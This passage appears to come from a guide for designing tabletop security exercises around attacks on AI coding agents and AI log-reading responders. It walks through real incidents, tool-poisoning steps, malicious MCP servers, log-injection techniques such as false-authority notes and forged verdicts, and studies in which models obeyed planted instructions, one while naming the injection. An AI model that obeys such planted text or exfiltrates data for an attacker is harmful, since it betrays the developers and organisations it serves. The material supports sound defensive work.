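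Reviewers can overlook such a change because they have so many to review. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) reports that Datadog, a monitoring company, receives nearly 10,000 internal and external pull requests a week. Datadog built a system to detect malicious ones, but most companies haven't.

Attackers seem to be moving in this direction. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a July 2026 report by the security company Check Point, which found attackers planting configuration files that agents load and trust from one session to the next. Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection of all kinds rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Some of that rise may come from better detection or from customers connecting more agents. Detected attempts don't necessarily succeed, so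 the figures are better evidence of attempted attacks than of data loss.

Closing the affected session does little against a planted file, because the next session loads it again. Deleting the file from the main branch helps more, but copies remain in branches created before the deletion, and merging one of those can bring the file back. Players who say they have removed the file should have to explain how they would find the other copies.

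Some configuration files contain hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at set moments, such as after each edit. Others start tool servers, which the next section covers. A hook runs without the model's involvement and may not appear in the record of the conversation. Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives companies access to Claude Code transcripts, doesn't cover local hooks or configurations, according to The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026). An analyst could therefore find nothing suspicious in a complete transcript and wrongly conclude that the agent did nothing harmful.

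### Tampering with the agent's own software

An attacker who can alter the agent's software doesn't need to get past the model's judgement. The altered program can read the developer's files itself, or send the model requests that the developer never made.

In July 2025, an attacker added a prompt to Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent that runs in the Visual Studio Code editor, telling it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker got in through a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration that had more access than it needed. Amazon published the altered extension as an official release on 17 July, and outside researchers alerted the company six days later. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error stopped the planted code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems. A tabletop exercise can use the same six-day delay but assume that the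 code ran.

The attack on Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, came a month later. A faulty GitHub workflow ran part of a pull request's title as a command, and the attacker used this flaw to steal the token for publishing Nx on npm. The malicious versions searched each machine for keys and passwords. They also looked for installed AI tools, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and ran them with approval prompts switched off, instructing them to find sensitive files. The malware then posted what it found in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts. A user alerted the Nx team about two hours after the first malicious version appeared, and npm removed the malicious versions just over four hours after it appeared.

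The malware in the Nx attack was already running with the developer's permissions and used the developer's AI tools as a convenient search program. Those tools had not been hijacked beforehand. In an exercise, the clue would be a session that began while the developer was in a meeting, with a request nobody typed.

The case of Cline, an open-source coding agent, shows how hostile text can lead to tampered software. The project used an AI agent to sort new GitHub issues. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that an issue's title could make this agent run commands, and that an attacker could then reach the credentials used to publish Cline. Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and, after getting no answer, published his findings on 9 February. The maintainers quickly fixed the workflow but revoked the wrong publishing token. On 17 February, someone used the still-active token to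 release version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines. The release was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times.

Outsiders brought both the Nx and Amazon attacks to light, so an exercise can realistically start with a customer's email or a stranger's post. The next question is which company machines installed the bad version while it was available. Many companies keep a list of approved software but can't tell what a given laptop installed between two and six o'clock on a particular morning, especially if the agent updates itself.

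When participants say "We rotated the keys", the facilitator can also draw on the Cline case and ask who checked afterwards whether the old keys still worked.

Attackers can also exploit flaws in how agents install software, without stealing a publishing token. *Discovering and exploiting a remote code execution vulnerability in OpenCode (GHSA-632h-h47v-g4x4)* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) describes one such flaw in the upgrade function of OpenCode, another coding agent. Under certain conditions, if a developer visited a malicious web page while OpenCode's local server was running, the page could make the server upgrade itself using a package the attacker controlled. The attack did not involve the model, so the model's transcript would show no trace of it.

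*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that researchers at AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Plugin marketplaces pin each plugin to a version that someone has reviewed. The agents requested that version but never checked that the code they received matched it. If a player says that the company allows only reviewed plugins, that policy is sensible, but this flaw would have defeated it.

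Some malicious packages spread by themselves. An altered version of the tensorlake package contained a worm that stole credentials and could use them to publish more infected packages, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). A company whose developers publish packages can therefore be infected and then infect others in the same incident. In an exercise, another company could call to ask why its systems are installing malware from the players' account.

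### Laptops and build systems

The same agent can run on a developer's laptop or in an automated build system, but an attack on each creates a different incident. A build system tests new code and often packages it for release. Some companies now run agents there to sort issues, review pull requests or repair failed tests.

| | Developer's laptop | Automated build system |
|---|---|---|
| Who is watching | The developer, some of the time | Usually nobody |
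| What starts the agent | A request from the developer | A new issue, a code change or a timer |
| Approval prompts | Possible, though often switched off | Impractical, because nobody is there to answer |
| Keys within reach | Personal accounts, test systems, sometimes production | Publishing tokens, signing keys, deployment accounts |
| What remains afterwards | Files, command history and perhaps a transcript | Whatever the system exported before deleting the machine |
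| Who else may suffer | Colleagues and the company's own systems | Everyone who installs the next release |

An attacker targeting an agent on a laptop has to wait for the developer to ask it for something, but in a public project's build system, a stranger may be able to start the agent by opening an issue, as in the Cline case. The attacker can also try several times overnight, rewording the issue after each failure, and the only sign may be a few odd issues that somebody closes in the morning.

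Running an agent in a sandbox, which limits what it can access, isn't enough protection. Hyrax's *Agentjacking is operational* (2026) reports that Tenet's package ran in a sandboxed Codex agent inside a pipeline on CircleCI, a commercial build service. Hyrax, which sells code review, presents this as a failure of network restrictions, but build systems routinely download packages from npm, so a sandbox that allows those downloads would also allow this one. The important restriction is keeping the publishing keys out of reach of any job that reads strangers' text.

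Build systems do have advantages for the defender. An engineer can give each job its own short-lived credentials and a fixed list of network addresses, which few developers would tolerate on their laptops. The jobs are also repetitive, so a new connection stands out more. Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax discusses several such controls, including separate identities, command policies and proxies that handle credentials, in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026). The designer should find out which of these the company has applied to its build jobs, including any that a developer may have added without review.

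For a first exercise, a laptop is probably the better setting because the players know it well and the developer can answer questions. A company that publishes software should follow it with a build-system scenario, since a compromise there is much worse for customers. A single session can also start with the laptop and move to the build system. The team contains the laptop and relaxes, then learns that the stolen token belonged to the release job.

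### Reviewing code written by a compromised agent

A hijacked agent may have done legitimate work all week, including changes that colleagues have reviewed and merged. Somebody has to decide what to do with that code. They can't rely on the agent's summary of each change, because it may have been generated from the same context as the attack.

Hyrax recommends looking for a few signs in the changes themselves:

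- network calls to domains that appear nowhere else in the code;
- new code that reads environment variables, where programs often keep keys, without a ticket that calls for it;
- edits near credential files or package-registry settings.

These checks are quick, and a computer can do most of them. But Hyrax goes too far in treating the review before a merge as the last dependable defence. In agentjacking, the command runs while the agent is investigating the error, before there is a change to review. A perfect review would keep bad code out of the product, but the attacker would already have the developer's keys.

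Some damage also produces none of these signs. An agent could remove a permission check, loosen a test that would have caught the removal, or choose an old version of a library with a known flaw, all without needing a new domain or a key. A reviewer has to compare the change with the original request and ask why each part is there, paying particular attention to login code, permissions, dependencies, build settings and the agent's own guidance files. An attacker may use one successful session to plant an instruction file for the next.

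The review should start with the session in which an agent first read the false error report, not on the date of the alert. If the report arrived on the 3rd, an agent first read it on the 5th and the alert came on the 11th, the review starts with the session on the 5th. If nobody can establish when an agent first read the report, the review starts on the 3rd, when it arrived. Before starting, the team also needs a list of the agent's changes, which can be hard to compile because many tools record the developer as the author.

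Reviewing everything a compromised agent wrote can take surprisingly long. If twelve developers each merge five agent-written changes a day and a tampered update goes unnoticed for six working days, the team has 360 changes to review. At twenty minutes each, that would take 120 hours. The team could return the code to its last version before the update and add back only the changes it has checked, which is safer but undoes six days of fixes. Or it could review the sensitive parts first and accept some risk in the rest. Either choice is defensible if somebody with authority makes it and records the reason.

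Reviewing the repository may miss the problem. The malicious Cline release changed only the package's settings, and the change never went through the project's source code. To find it, the company would have to compare the published package with one built from clean source on a clean machine. Asking who knows how to do that is a reasonable test of a response plan.

### Facts to fix and decisions to force

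A designer can now write the technical part of the facilitator's truth. The entries below suit an agentjacking scenario.

| Fact | Example entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Route | A false error report arrived on Monday and is still open | Can another agent read it? |
| First compromise | Tuesday, 14:20, on one developer's laptop | Where does the code review start? |
| Permissions | The developer can merge code and start a release, but cannot read the signing key | What was within the agent's reach? |
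| Approval settings | The developer chose "always allow" for package commands in March | Did anyone see the command? |
| Logs | The transcript exists, but the laptop's network records cover only three days | Can the team prove what left? |
| Other exposure | Four colleagues use the same connection, and one ran the same command on Wednesday | Is one session enough? |

Reach here means everything the agent could have read, changed or sent, whether or not anyone knows it did. Players often list only what the transcript shows, because that list is shorter. In this example, the transcript contains the command that fetched the package but not what the package did when it ran.

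The approval entry is usually more instructive if the developer approved the command because it appeared under the name of a trusted error tracker and looked like the eleven others that afternoon. Players then have to consider whether approval prompts work at all when people see so many of them. If the agent instead runs every command without asking, players may conclude that the developer was careless and spend the session on blame.

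**One session or all agents.** Stopping the single session interrupts almost no work and may be enough if somebody also removes the false report. Stopping every agent protects the four colleagues but interrupts the whole development team, perhaps including the people repairing an unrelated outage. The players should decide before they learn about the second laptop. If they stop only one session, the facilitator can report that a colleague's agent contacted the same unfamiliar server. If they stop everything, a manager can ask when work will resume and what evidence would justify it. Some teams will leave the agents on but block commands and new packages, which is often a good answer if somebody present can change the setting for everyone.

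If the agent was compromised by a tampered update, however, closing the session and starting a new one leaves the bad software in place, and reinstalling the agent may fetch the same version again. If the players announce a restart as their containment step, the facilitator should let them discover this.

**Whether to trust merged code.** The facilitator can hand out a list of nineteen changes merged since Tuesday, three of which are already in the product. One adds a network call that turns out to be legitimate. Another looks harmless but removes a permission check. The players need to decide who will review the changes, in what order, and whether the three live ones stay in place during the review. They don't need to find the flaw, since the exercise doesn't test programming. If the developer who used the agent offers to review everything alone, the facilitator should see whether anyone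 objects.

**Whether to halt releases.** Halting releases is the natural choice if the agent could reach the publishing system, and it is an easy one when no release is due. The scenario should therefore include an urgent release, such as a fix for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting. Shipping the fix could deliver the attacker's code to every customer, but holding it leaves them exposed to the flaw. The team might build the fix by hand from an older, clean version, if its engineers still know how to make a release without the automated system. An engineer who says this would take an hour should have to name the machine and key they would use and the last person who did it.

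## The malicious MCP server and the pivot through connected tools

In the Sentry attack, a legitimate MCP server passed on an attacker's text. When the server itself is malicious, the attacker writes both the tool descriptions and the results. If the server runs on a developer's laptop, the attacker can also run code of their choice there.

A company can end up with a malicious MCP server in four ways. The server may be malicious when someone installs it, or it may start out harmless and change after approval. An attacker may break into the platform that hosts it, or a configuration file in a code repository may start it when a developer opens the project. Responders need to know which happened because the evidence may be in a package registry, another company's logs or the project's history, depending on the route.

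OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a server of the first kind. The npm package mcp-server-postgres imitates the name of the official server for PostgreSQL databases. Its installation script sends the machine's name and other details to a remote address. The script runs before any agent calls the tool, so even if a developer removes the package a minute later, the details have already been sent.

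### postmark-mcp

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as invoices and password resets from their applications. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send mail through Postmark, was secretly copying every message to the package's developer. The first fifteen versions had worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a line that put an address at giftshop.club in the blind-copy field.

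Accounts differ on whether the package was official. Postmark says it was not, and that the company had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident. The confusion probably arose because a genuine project had the same name. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* attributes that project to a Postmark employee. According to Koi, the attacker copied the genuine code from GitHub, added the line and published the result on npm. The package was therefore an impostor from its first version, but it did not steal mail until version 1.0.16.

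ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. The Hacker News (2025) gives the same release date. These dates don't support Koi's suggestion that users had trusted the package for months. Paubox, an email company, puts total downloads at 1,643. Koi admits that its estimate of 300 organisations leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day is a guess, so a designer shouldn't use it as a measured result.

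The attack worked without deceiving the model. The agent asked the server to send a message, and the server sent it and reported success. An approval prompt would have shown only the correct recipient, because the server added the other recipient afterwards. The company's network would probably have shown only its usual connection to Postmark, so the mail logs would be the best evidence. To work out what leaked, responders would have to search the contents of the messages for passwords and keys that people had emailed.

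When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying, but installed copies kept running. If players are relieved that the package is gone from npm, the facilitator can ask how its removal affects the copy on a colleague's laptop.

### The Smithery hosting flaw

Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, also hosts servers for its users. GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked credentials, found in June 2025 that one faulty setting exposed all of them:

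1. A user submitted a server's code with a settings file, and Smithery built and ran it.
2. One setting named the folder to build from. Smithery accepted a folder outside the user's own code, so the researchers could read files on the build machine.
3. One of those files contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud service that ran the hosted servers. Smithery used it to store software images, but the token could also control machines.
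4. The token opened an account with 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers, and let the researchers run commands on them.
5. On one server, they recorded incoming requests and found a client's key for a search service.

GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian published its account on 15 October and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

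A customer affected by such a breach might find no trace of it in its own records, because it installed nothing new and its agent behaved normally. A good opening inject is a notice in which the hosting company says it fixed a flaw four months ago and has no evidence of misuse. The players then have to decide whether to replace every key they gave the company. They should ask which logs the company based its conclusion on and how far back those logs go. GitGuardian notes that most MCP servers use long-lived keys, so a key stolen in June could easily still work in October.

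### Cursor and servers that a repository starts

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. A project can include a file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one, and Cursor asked the developer to approve a server the first time it appeared. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval to the server's name and never rechecked the command. They first submitted a harmless command and, after a user approved it, replaced it with one that gave them remote control of the machine. Cursor ran the new command without asking each time the user opened the project.

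The attacker needs permission to change the shared repository or the file on the victim's machine, according to *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The attacker could be a contractor or someone with a stolen developer account, but not a stranger who can only open issues. Tenable, a security company, reports that nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

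Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so a company that uses release notes to prioritize updates could have delayed this one. Cursor now prompts the user again after any change to the configuration, even an added space, which fixes the flaw.

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that in an interactive session, Claude Code asks each user to approve a project's servers, but it loads them without asking when a script runs Claude Code. An automated build job could therefore start a server without giving any developer the chance to refuse it.

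### Tool poisoning step by step

None of these three attacks had to mislead a language model. Tool poisoning does. Suppose that a developer installs a server that looks up public holidays:

1. The tool's description explains accurately what the tool does, then adds that company policy requires a copy of the project's settings file with each request.
2. The description enters the model's context, along with those from the other connected servers, before the developer has asked for anything.
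3. The developer asks whether the planned release date falls on a holiday.
4. The model treats the added sentence as part of the tool's instructions and requests the settings file through a different, honest server.
5. The host carries out the request with the developer's permissions, and the file's contents enter the context.
6. The model calls the holiday tool and includes the contents as a parameter, which delivers them to the attacker.
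7. The server returns the correct answer.

The attacker can also hide the instruction in the description of a single input field or in a tool's result. The server returns a result after the agent makes a request, so the attacker can tailor the result to that request.

In another version, the description directs the model to send the file with an email tool that is already connected. The agent may never call the holiday tool, so responders who search the logs for calls to the suspicious server would find none and might wrongly clear it.

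### How often agents obey

For *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attacks on 18 models in July 2026. They used eleven agent frameworks, plus a direct connection to a model without a framework. Each agent had a benign MCP server, a malicious one, a planted secret and an ordinary task. A monitored web server stood in for the attacker.

The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 scored runs, or 22.9%. Most of these successes were calls aimed at the attacker's address, and the secret was confirmed to have arrived in only 255 runs, about 3% of the total. The 3% figure understates the danger, because in 1,067 runs the agent called a tool on the hostile server that the researchers had built to send nothing onward. In a real attack, any data in such a call would already have reached the attacker.

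The model made far more difference than the framework. Claude Fable 5 failed in 0.4% of its scored runs, GPT-5.5 in 12.4% and Amazon Nova Pro in 49.7%, while nine of the twelve configurations fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. Newer Claude models resisted better than older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2 (43.7% against 21.6%), so a company should repeat its tests after changing models. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those runs it identified the attack as a prompt injection and still carried it out, so a warning in a transcript doesn't prove that the agent stopped.

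A low rate can still matter because the agent reads a poisoned description in every session. If each session had an independent 0.4% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 200 sessions would be 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. Real sessions aren't independent, and 0.4% is an average over 45 attacks, so a particular attack could work much more often or never. The attacks were also fixed in advance and came from published techniques, so an attacker who adapts to one company's agent may do better.

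*When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates, from 72% to 99.7%, for eight older models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The two studies used different attacks as well as different models, so the gap doesn't measure how much models have improved. The agents in Liu and colleagues' tests also completed at least 91% of users' requests, so users would seldom have noticed a problem.

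In the paper's tests, attacks succeeded more often through a familiar tool with an altered description (95.2%) than through a new tool (82.8%). The paper attributes this to a bias towards familiar tools, but the hidden instructions were also worded differently in the two cases, so that explanation is uncertain.

A poisoned tool description is a believable cause for the incident in an exercise if the company's own agent follows one in testing. If the agent refuses every time, the designer can use a malicious code change like the one in postmark-mcp, which works even when the model resists poisoned descriptions.

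### The pivot through the agent

The attack in the holiday example is a tool-server pivot. The hostile server had no password for the honest one and no network connection to it, but the agent had access to both. The agent carried the attacker's instruction to the honest server and the settings file back to the hostile one.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a user had connected a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description led the agent to read messages through the trusted server and hand them over. The description was harmless at installation and changed only after the second use, so a reviewer who tested the tool once would have approved it.

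The WhatsApp server did what its user's agent requested. Its log would show valid access by the right account, and patching the server or changing its password would not remove the instruction. Responders have to look at everything else connected to the agent at the time.

Agents sometimes move secrets between servers without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on routine tasks with honest servers and planted credentials. Some tasks required only a summary, report or script that didn't need the credentials, but the models still copied credentials across a boundary in 11.5% to 41.3% of those runs. A key in the wrong system is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and an exercise designer can plant one as a false lead.

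### Counting leak paths

Suppose an agent can read three private sources: a customer database, a code repository and a folder of staff records. It can also send information out through email and a public issue tracker. Each source can leak through either channel, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 possible paths.

| Arrangement | Paths within a session |
|---|---|
| All sources and both channels together | 3 × 2 = 6 |
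| Without email | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Sources in one session, channels in another | (3 × 0) + (0 × 2) = 0 |

Removing one source instead would leave four paths. Separation does best, and it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

But the count is accurate only if the list of channels is complete, and people tend to list only tools meant for sending things. A hostile holiday server is also a channel, because its operator receives every parameter the agent supplies. Adding it to the first arrangement gives 3 × 3 = 9 paths, and adding it to the session that holds only sources gives three paths, where the table shows none. A web search can leak data through the search terms, and a page request can leak data through the address. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, also includes logs that an attacker reads later and small pieces of data that are harmless separately but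 sensitive when combined.

Data can cross between separate sessions through shared files, stored memory or a person copying text. A local server can also read the disk without involving the agent. The count also treats all paths as equally likely, but Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 copied credentials from web pages into local storage in 74.4% of runs and from files into documents in only 2.6%.

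The calculation also leaves out damage that doesn't involve a leak, such as deleting the customer database. Players can still use it to see quickly which connection to remove first.

### How well the defences work

Companies have to choose their own defences, because software suppliers mostly decline to. Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions for attacks. They sent five reports to four organisations, all of which rejected them. The maintainers of the protocol's software kit said the host was responsible, LangChain said its library should pass descriptions on unchanged, and Microsoft said its documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. Microsoft's answer is reasonable for a server the customer wrote, but much less so for one a developer found on npm.

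A company can pin a server's package version. It can also store a fingerprint of each tool's description and inputs and require new approval when either changes. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined eight clients and scanners and found none that prompted for approval again when a tool began to accept a wider range of inputs, although it could not determine the behaviour of two.

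They also counted how many new approvals stricter checking would require, using 604 releases of 39 public servers. Pinning descriptions and inputs would have required 2,004 new approvals for existing tools. Popular third-party servers accounted for 1,895 of these over 228 updates, more than eight per update. Requiring approval only when a change could give the tool more freedom would have taken 645 in total. At least 76 changes kept old requests working but added or widened an input that affects what a tool acts on, where data goes or how the tool runs. One of these changes let an agent choose which program would interpret its commands.

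Neither rule detects a server whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same, as happened with postmark-mcp. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a check that repeats test requests and compares the answers with earlier ones. Seven tools' answers changed while every recorded server version stayed the same, though such changes can be innocent, as with a tool that reports current conditions. In a simulated swap after approval, the check reduced corrupted calls from 93 to 20 across 16 tasks. It would probably have missed postmark-mcp, because that server's answers looked normal.

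**Allowlists and scanners.** An allowlist, which permits only approved servers, needs to record each server's publisher, source and version. One that recorded only the name "postmark-mcp" would have admitted the impostor. Scanners can partly help with the review. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

Many hosts run tools without requiring a person's approval. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined 41 open-source applications and development kits and found that 32 had no approval step by default. They then paired 25 of the applications with a sample of tools that can delete data, send messages or do other lasting harm. In 60.7% of pairs, the tool could run without approval.

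Prompting for every tool not marked as safe would cut this to 5.4%, but it would also raise the share of harmless tools in the sample that trigger a prompt from 32.5% to 82.6%. The calculation assumes that servers are honest, but a hostile server can mark its own tool as read-only.

A gateway sits between the agent and its servers, where it can log, block or alter calls. The NSA warns that gateways designed for MCP are still immature. Li and colleagues tested a guard that removed known secrets before the agent could write them elsewhere. In 39 paired runs with one model on the route from web pages to local storage, the share of runs that leaked fell from 79.5% to 51.3%.

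Network monitoring can find malicious code that description scanners miss, and *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) reports near-perfect detection with few false alarms. But a monitor that checked only network destinations would have missed the emails that postmark-mcp copied, because it sent the copies through Postmark.

**Isolation.** The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, running them with narrow permissions and limiting outgoing connections to listed addresses. Shaikh and Montaruli's study offers some evidence for restricting outgoing calls. The AG2 framework rarely completed such calls, and none of its 810 runs contacted the attacker's server, whichever model was in use. This was an unintended effect of AG2's design, and Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how many legitimate tasks it would also have blocked.

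Separation has a similar drawback. An agent that answers customers needs both their records and a way to reply, so somebody has to approve each reply or build a narrow program that passes only the necessary fields.

The three real cases are a useful check on any player who says that one of these controls would have solved the problem:

| Control | postmark-mcp | Smithery | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
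| Pinned package version | Delays the theft until an upgrade | No effect on a breached host | No effect if the attacker changes the command |
| New approval after a description changes | No effect, because only the code changed | Helps only if the attacker edits descriptions | No effect, because the command runs at startup |
| Approval of each tool call | Shows only the intended recipient | Does not protect keys already on the server | No tool call to approve |
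| Separate sessions | Keeps other data out of the mail session | Limits planted instructions but not key theft | No effect on the command itself |
| Narrow, short-lived keys | Does not protect the mail | Limits use of stolen keys | Limits what the command can reach |

### Installations, versions and connections in the scenario

To write the facilitator's truth, the designer needs to know who installed the server, which versions ran where and what else each agent could use. In this invented example, the holiday server's publisher released a hostile version on 3 November and quietly replaced it with a clean one on 9 November.

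| Installation | How it got there | Version from 3 to 9 November | Other connected tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's laptop | She installed it in March | Hostile from 4 November | Customer database, email |
| Nine colleagues' laptops | Ana added it to the project's configuration in April | Hostile on five, old on four | Private code, public issue tracker |
| Nightly build job | It loads the same configuration | Hostile every night | Private code, package publishing |
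| A contractor's laptop | He copied the project in May | Unknown | Unknown |

The players first hear only about Ana's laptop, where the current version is clean, so somebody may conclude that the alert was false. A player could correct this mistake by thinking to ask for the package manager's history, if the laptop keeps one.

Finding the other installations should be difficult. The company's list of approved software may omit them, and a network scan won't find servers that exchange messages with the agent on the same machine. The team has to search user settings, project files, build jobs and accounts with hosting platforms. The facilitator should ask who can run that search today, including on the contractor's laptop, and what the team will do about machines it can't check.

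The team then has to decide how much to treat as exposed. The customer database belongs in the investigation because the hostile version ran with Ana's permissions for five days and could have reached the database without the agent. Players may want to leave it out because Ana's transcript shows only three holiday queries and no access to the database. The team can keep a second list of what the records confirm, so that nobody tells customers a possible theft is certain.

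Finally, an executive asks whether to disable every tool server. Blocking only the holiday server is enough if the team can find every installation of it and trusts the other servers. Disabling them all also protects the contractor's machine and any installation the team has missed, if the setting reaches them, but it stops support staff from answering customers through an agent. Cutting off only email and the issue tracker is a poor compromise while the holiday server is still running, because that server can receive data itself.

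A later inject can change the right response by having the hosting platform announce a breach. Every server it runs is then suspect, so blocking one by name makes little sense. If the players choose to disable all MCP servers, the facilitator should ask which setting does this, who can change it and whether it stops servers that are already running.

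## Poisoned evidence and the AI responder

An AI responder has to read logs, and attackers can write some of what those logs contain. When somebody tries to log in with a user name that doesn't exist, the server records the name. A web server also records the user agent, a line in which the visitor's software identifies itself, and the visitor can put anything there. Companies log failed attacks too, so an attacker can get text to the AI responder without breaking in.

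An attacker's text can reach an AI agent even if a firewall blocks the request that carries it. At the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026, Tenet showed a version of its "ghostjacking" attack that uses Cloudflare, a service that filters web traffic. According to SC Media, the attacker hides instructions in the user-agent header of a request that Cloudflare's firewall blocks and logs. An AI agent reads the log entry later, when someone asks it to review the errors.

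A company can keep a coding agent away from strangers' web pages, but an AI responder needs to read attackers' text for most investigations. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's DEF CON 34 poster, describes the logs a responder reads as written in large part by attackers. That is probably an exaggeration for most companies, where employees and routine software produce most entries. But the suspicious entries matter most in an investigation, and attackers are most likely to have written those.

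### Four kinds of harm

The AI responder may close an alert about a real attack, which is the hardest harm to notice because nobody hears about the alert again. For *The Weight of Evidence*, another DEF CON 34 poster, Wilson built an alert-sorting agent and altered one piece of evidence in each trial. A single field under the attacker's control could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning stayed coherent, so a wrong closure looked sound. Wilson recommends monitoring for silent closures before anything else.

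A misleading summary can send responders to the wrong place. A consultant at LevelBlue, a security company, put instructions for an AI model in the user name and domain fields while trying to log in to a Windows machine. The documentation gave a limit of 20 characters for the user name, but Windows recorded all 120 characters entered in each field. A model's summary of one such failed login gave the source as a payroll workstation, with a false network address, and recommended investigating that address. An analyst who followed this advice would examine a healthy payroll computer while the attack continued elsewhere. Microsoft decided that the issue did not need an immediate fix.

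The AI responder may also recommend a harmful repair, such as installing an old version of a program with a known flaw. If a person has to carry out the repair, they may still catch the mistake.

That chance disappears when the AI responder can act alone. Nguyen tested a deployed system in which a model read logs and controlled a firewall. Text in the logs led to a harmful action in three of eight scenarios. In one of these, the system blocked the network's gateway, which the machines behind it need to reach outside networks.

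### False authority and forged structure

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often planted text spoils three tasks: labelling log entries as malicious or benign, summarising them, and recommending a response. They tested four kinds of text:

- a direct order to ignore previous instructions;
- a false claim of authority, such as a note in which a security administrator approves the entry;
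- forged structure, such as a fake end-of-log mark followed by a verdict;
- an order disguised as encoded data.

They also compared four levels of defence. The weakest level had no defence. The next put labels around each field and told the model not to treat the contents as instructions. The other two kept the labels and added either a filter for suspicious phrases or a fixed set of permitted answers. Three tasks, four kinds of text and four levels of defence gave 48 conditions. Each condition used 200 artificial log entries, 120 of them malicious, with the planted text in one field of every malicious entry.

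Neither direct nor disguised orders ever got a malicious entry labelled benign. Without defences, false claims of authority succeeded for 68% of malicious entries, and forged structure spoiled 96% of summaries. A summary counted as spoiled if it left out the attack, played it down or accepted the false verdict.

| Task and planted text | No defence | Labels | Labels and filter | Labels and fixed answers |
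|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Labelling, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Fixed answers were the strongest defence on average, cutting the attack success rate across all four kinds of text from 26.6% to 11.8%. But an attacker would avoid the two kinds that rarely worked, and for the other two, false authority and forged structure, the average fell from about half to just under a quarter.

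The best defence also depends on the task. When the model was classifying entries, false-authority attacks succeeded more than twice as often with fixed answers as with labels alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that restricting the model's choice of answers tips more doubtful cases towards "benign". Gaps of less than about nine percentage points may be due to chance, so the filter's 22% is not clearly worse than the 15% for labels alone.

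The model was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a current product would fail. The ranking of tasks is more useful to an exercise designer, because a summary gives the model more freedom to leave something out.

Filters that check one log entry at a time can also miss planted text that is split across several entries. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), attacks split this way succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with an average of 83.4% for all the attacks tested across three production models. Combining input filtering, stronger model instructions and output checks reduced the success rate to 8.4%.

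### Why the simulated analyst was wrong

Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simulated analyst, a program that imitates a language model's decisions using success rates from earlier research. For direct orders with no defences in place, it predicted that 92% of malicious entries would be labelled benign, but the real figure was zero. The earlier research had found such orders effective, but developers have since trained models to resist them.

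For forged structure in undefended summaries, the simulation predicted 95% and the real figure was 96%. However, it underestimated how well the same attack would work against the defences. Across the labelling conditions, its predictions correlated with the real results at only 0.22.

An exercise designer who invents the AI responder's summary can easily make the same mistake. It is better to run the company's own AI responder on the scenario's logs, give players the unedited output, and repeat the run if the model changes before the exercise.

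### When five alerts disappear

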